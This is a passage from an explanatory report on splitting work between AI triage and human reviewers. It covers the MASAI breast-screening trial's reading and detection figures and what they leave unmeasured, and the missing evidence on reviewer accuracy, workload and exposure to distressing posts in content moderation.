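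The counts from the first 80,000 women give a rough estimate of that next step's effects. If nobody had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, screening in the AI group would have missed six of the 244 cancers it found, and readings would have dropped from 46,345 to about 15,900. About one in 39 of the remaining mammograms would have shown cancer, instead of one in 164. Radiologists might not perform as they did in the trial if cancer were that much more common among the mammograms they read.

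The time saved is also uncertain, because the researchers counted readings, not hours. Lång and colleagues estimate that the AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour. But the trial mostly removed second readings of lower-risk mammograms, and the German radiologists read mammograms tagged normal about twice as fast as unclassified ones. If the Swedish radiologists also read lower-risk mammograms faster, they saved less than 44% of their reading time.

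The trial also doesn't show why radiologists found more cancers, because it introduced the risk scores, the marks and a different number of readers per mammogram together. The radiologists didn't just follow the AI, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of risk.

Detection did not decline as the radiologists gained experience with the system. Subtracting the earlier totals from the final ones gives the rates for women screened after the first 80,000, which were 7.2 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.6 in the control group. This gap is wider than the one among the first 80,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better or come to trust it more, although chance could also explain the wider gap. Lång and colleagues warn that trust could turn into over-reliance after good trial results, so a hospital would need to keep measuring.

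The table compares what each study measured about the cases left to people, or the nearest equivalent.

| Study | Evidence | Human performance on the remaining cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decision referral, CoDoC and the Dutch simulation | Past records | Taken from decisions that radiologists made while reading everything |
| PRAIM | Live work, with radiologists choosing when to use the AI | Reading times with AI, and cancers found with and without AI |
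| MASAI | Randomised trial | Cancers found at each risk score, but only in the AI group |

MASAI could still provide the missing comparison. The AI did not score the control group's mammograms during the trial, but the researchers planned to store the images for later analysis. If the AI scored the control images now, the researchers could check whether radiologists caught more of the cancers among high-risk mammograms when they knew the risk.

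### What is missing for moderation

Moderation platforms divide far more cases between models and people than hospitals do. But a limited search found no published measurements of how accurately human reviewers judge the posts that automation leaves to them, or of how this division affects their workload or wellbeing.

Facebook's four million posts per reviewer a month, mentioned earlier, at least give a rough idea of how little people can review. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each post for 160 hours a month would get through 19,200, or about 0.5% of them, and the rest would stay up or come down without a reviewer seeing them.

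A platform's own statistics can easily misrepresent this division. Suppose that on the comment site, the model decides 80% of all comments, removing 60 and keeping 740, while the moderator removes 40 of the rest. The site could truthfully report that 60% of removals are automatic, but that figure would leave out the 740 comments the model kept.

Successful appeals are also a poor measure of errors. If six of the model's 60 removals were wrong and three of the six commenters appealed and won, the site would reverse 5% of automatic removals, but the true error rate among removals would be 10%. Abusive comments that the model wrongly kept would not appear in this figure.

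Automation might not spare reviewers much distressing material either. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 comments are distressing, and the 200 that the model defers to the moderator include 30 of them. She sees 20 fewer distressing comments, but they make up 15% of her reading instead of 5%. If the site fills the time she saves with more deferred comments, she reads about 333, as in the earlier example, and sees about 50 distressing ones again. A platform would have to measure whether this is worse for her than the original queue.

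Reviewers' accuracy is harder to measure in moderation than in breast screening, because no biopsy or later diagnosis can settle whether a comment was abusive. A platform would need several people to judge a sample of posts without seeing the earlier decision. It could then have the model score every post, as in PRAIM, including those that go to reviewers with an undivided queue. This would let it compare those reviewers' accuracy on the kinds of posts the model defers with the accuracy of reviewers who see only deferred posts.
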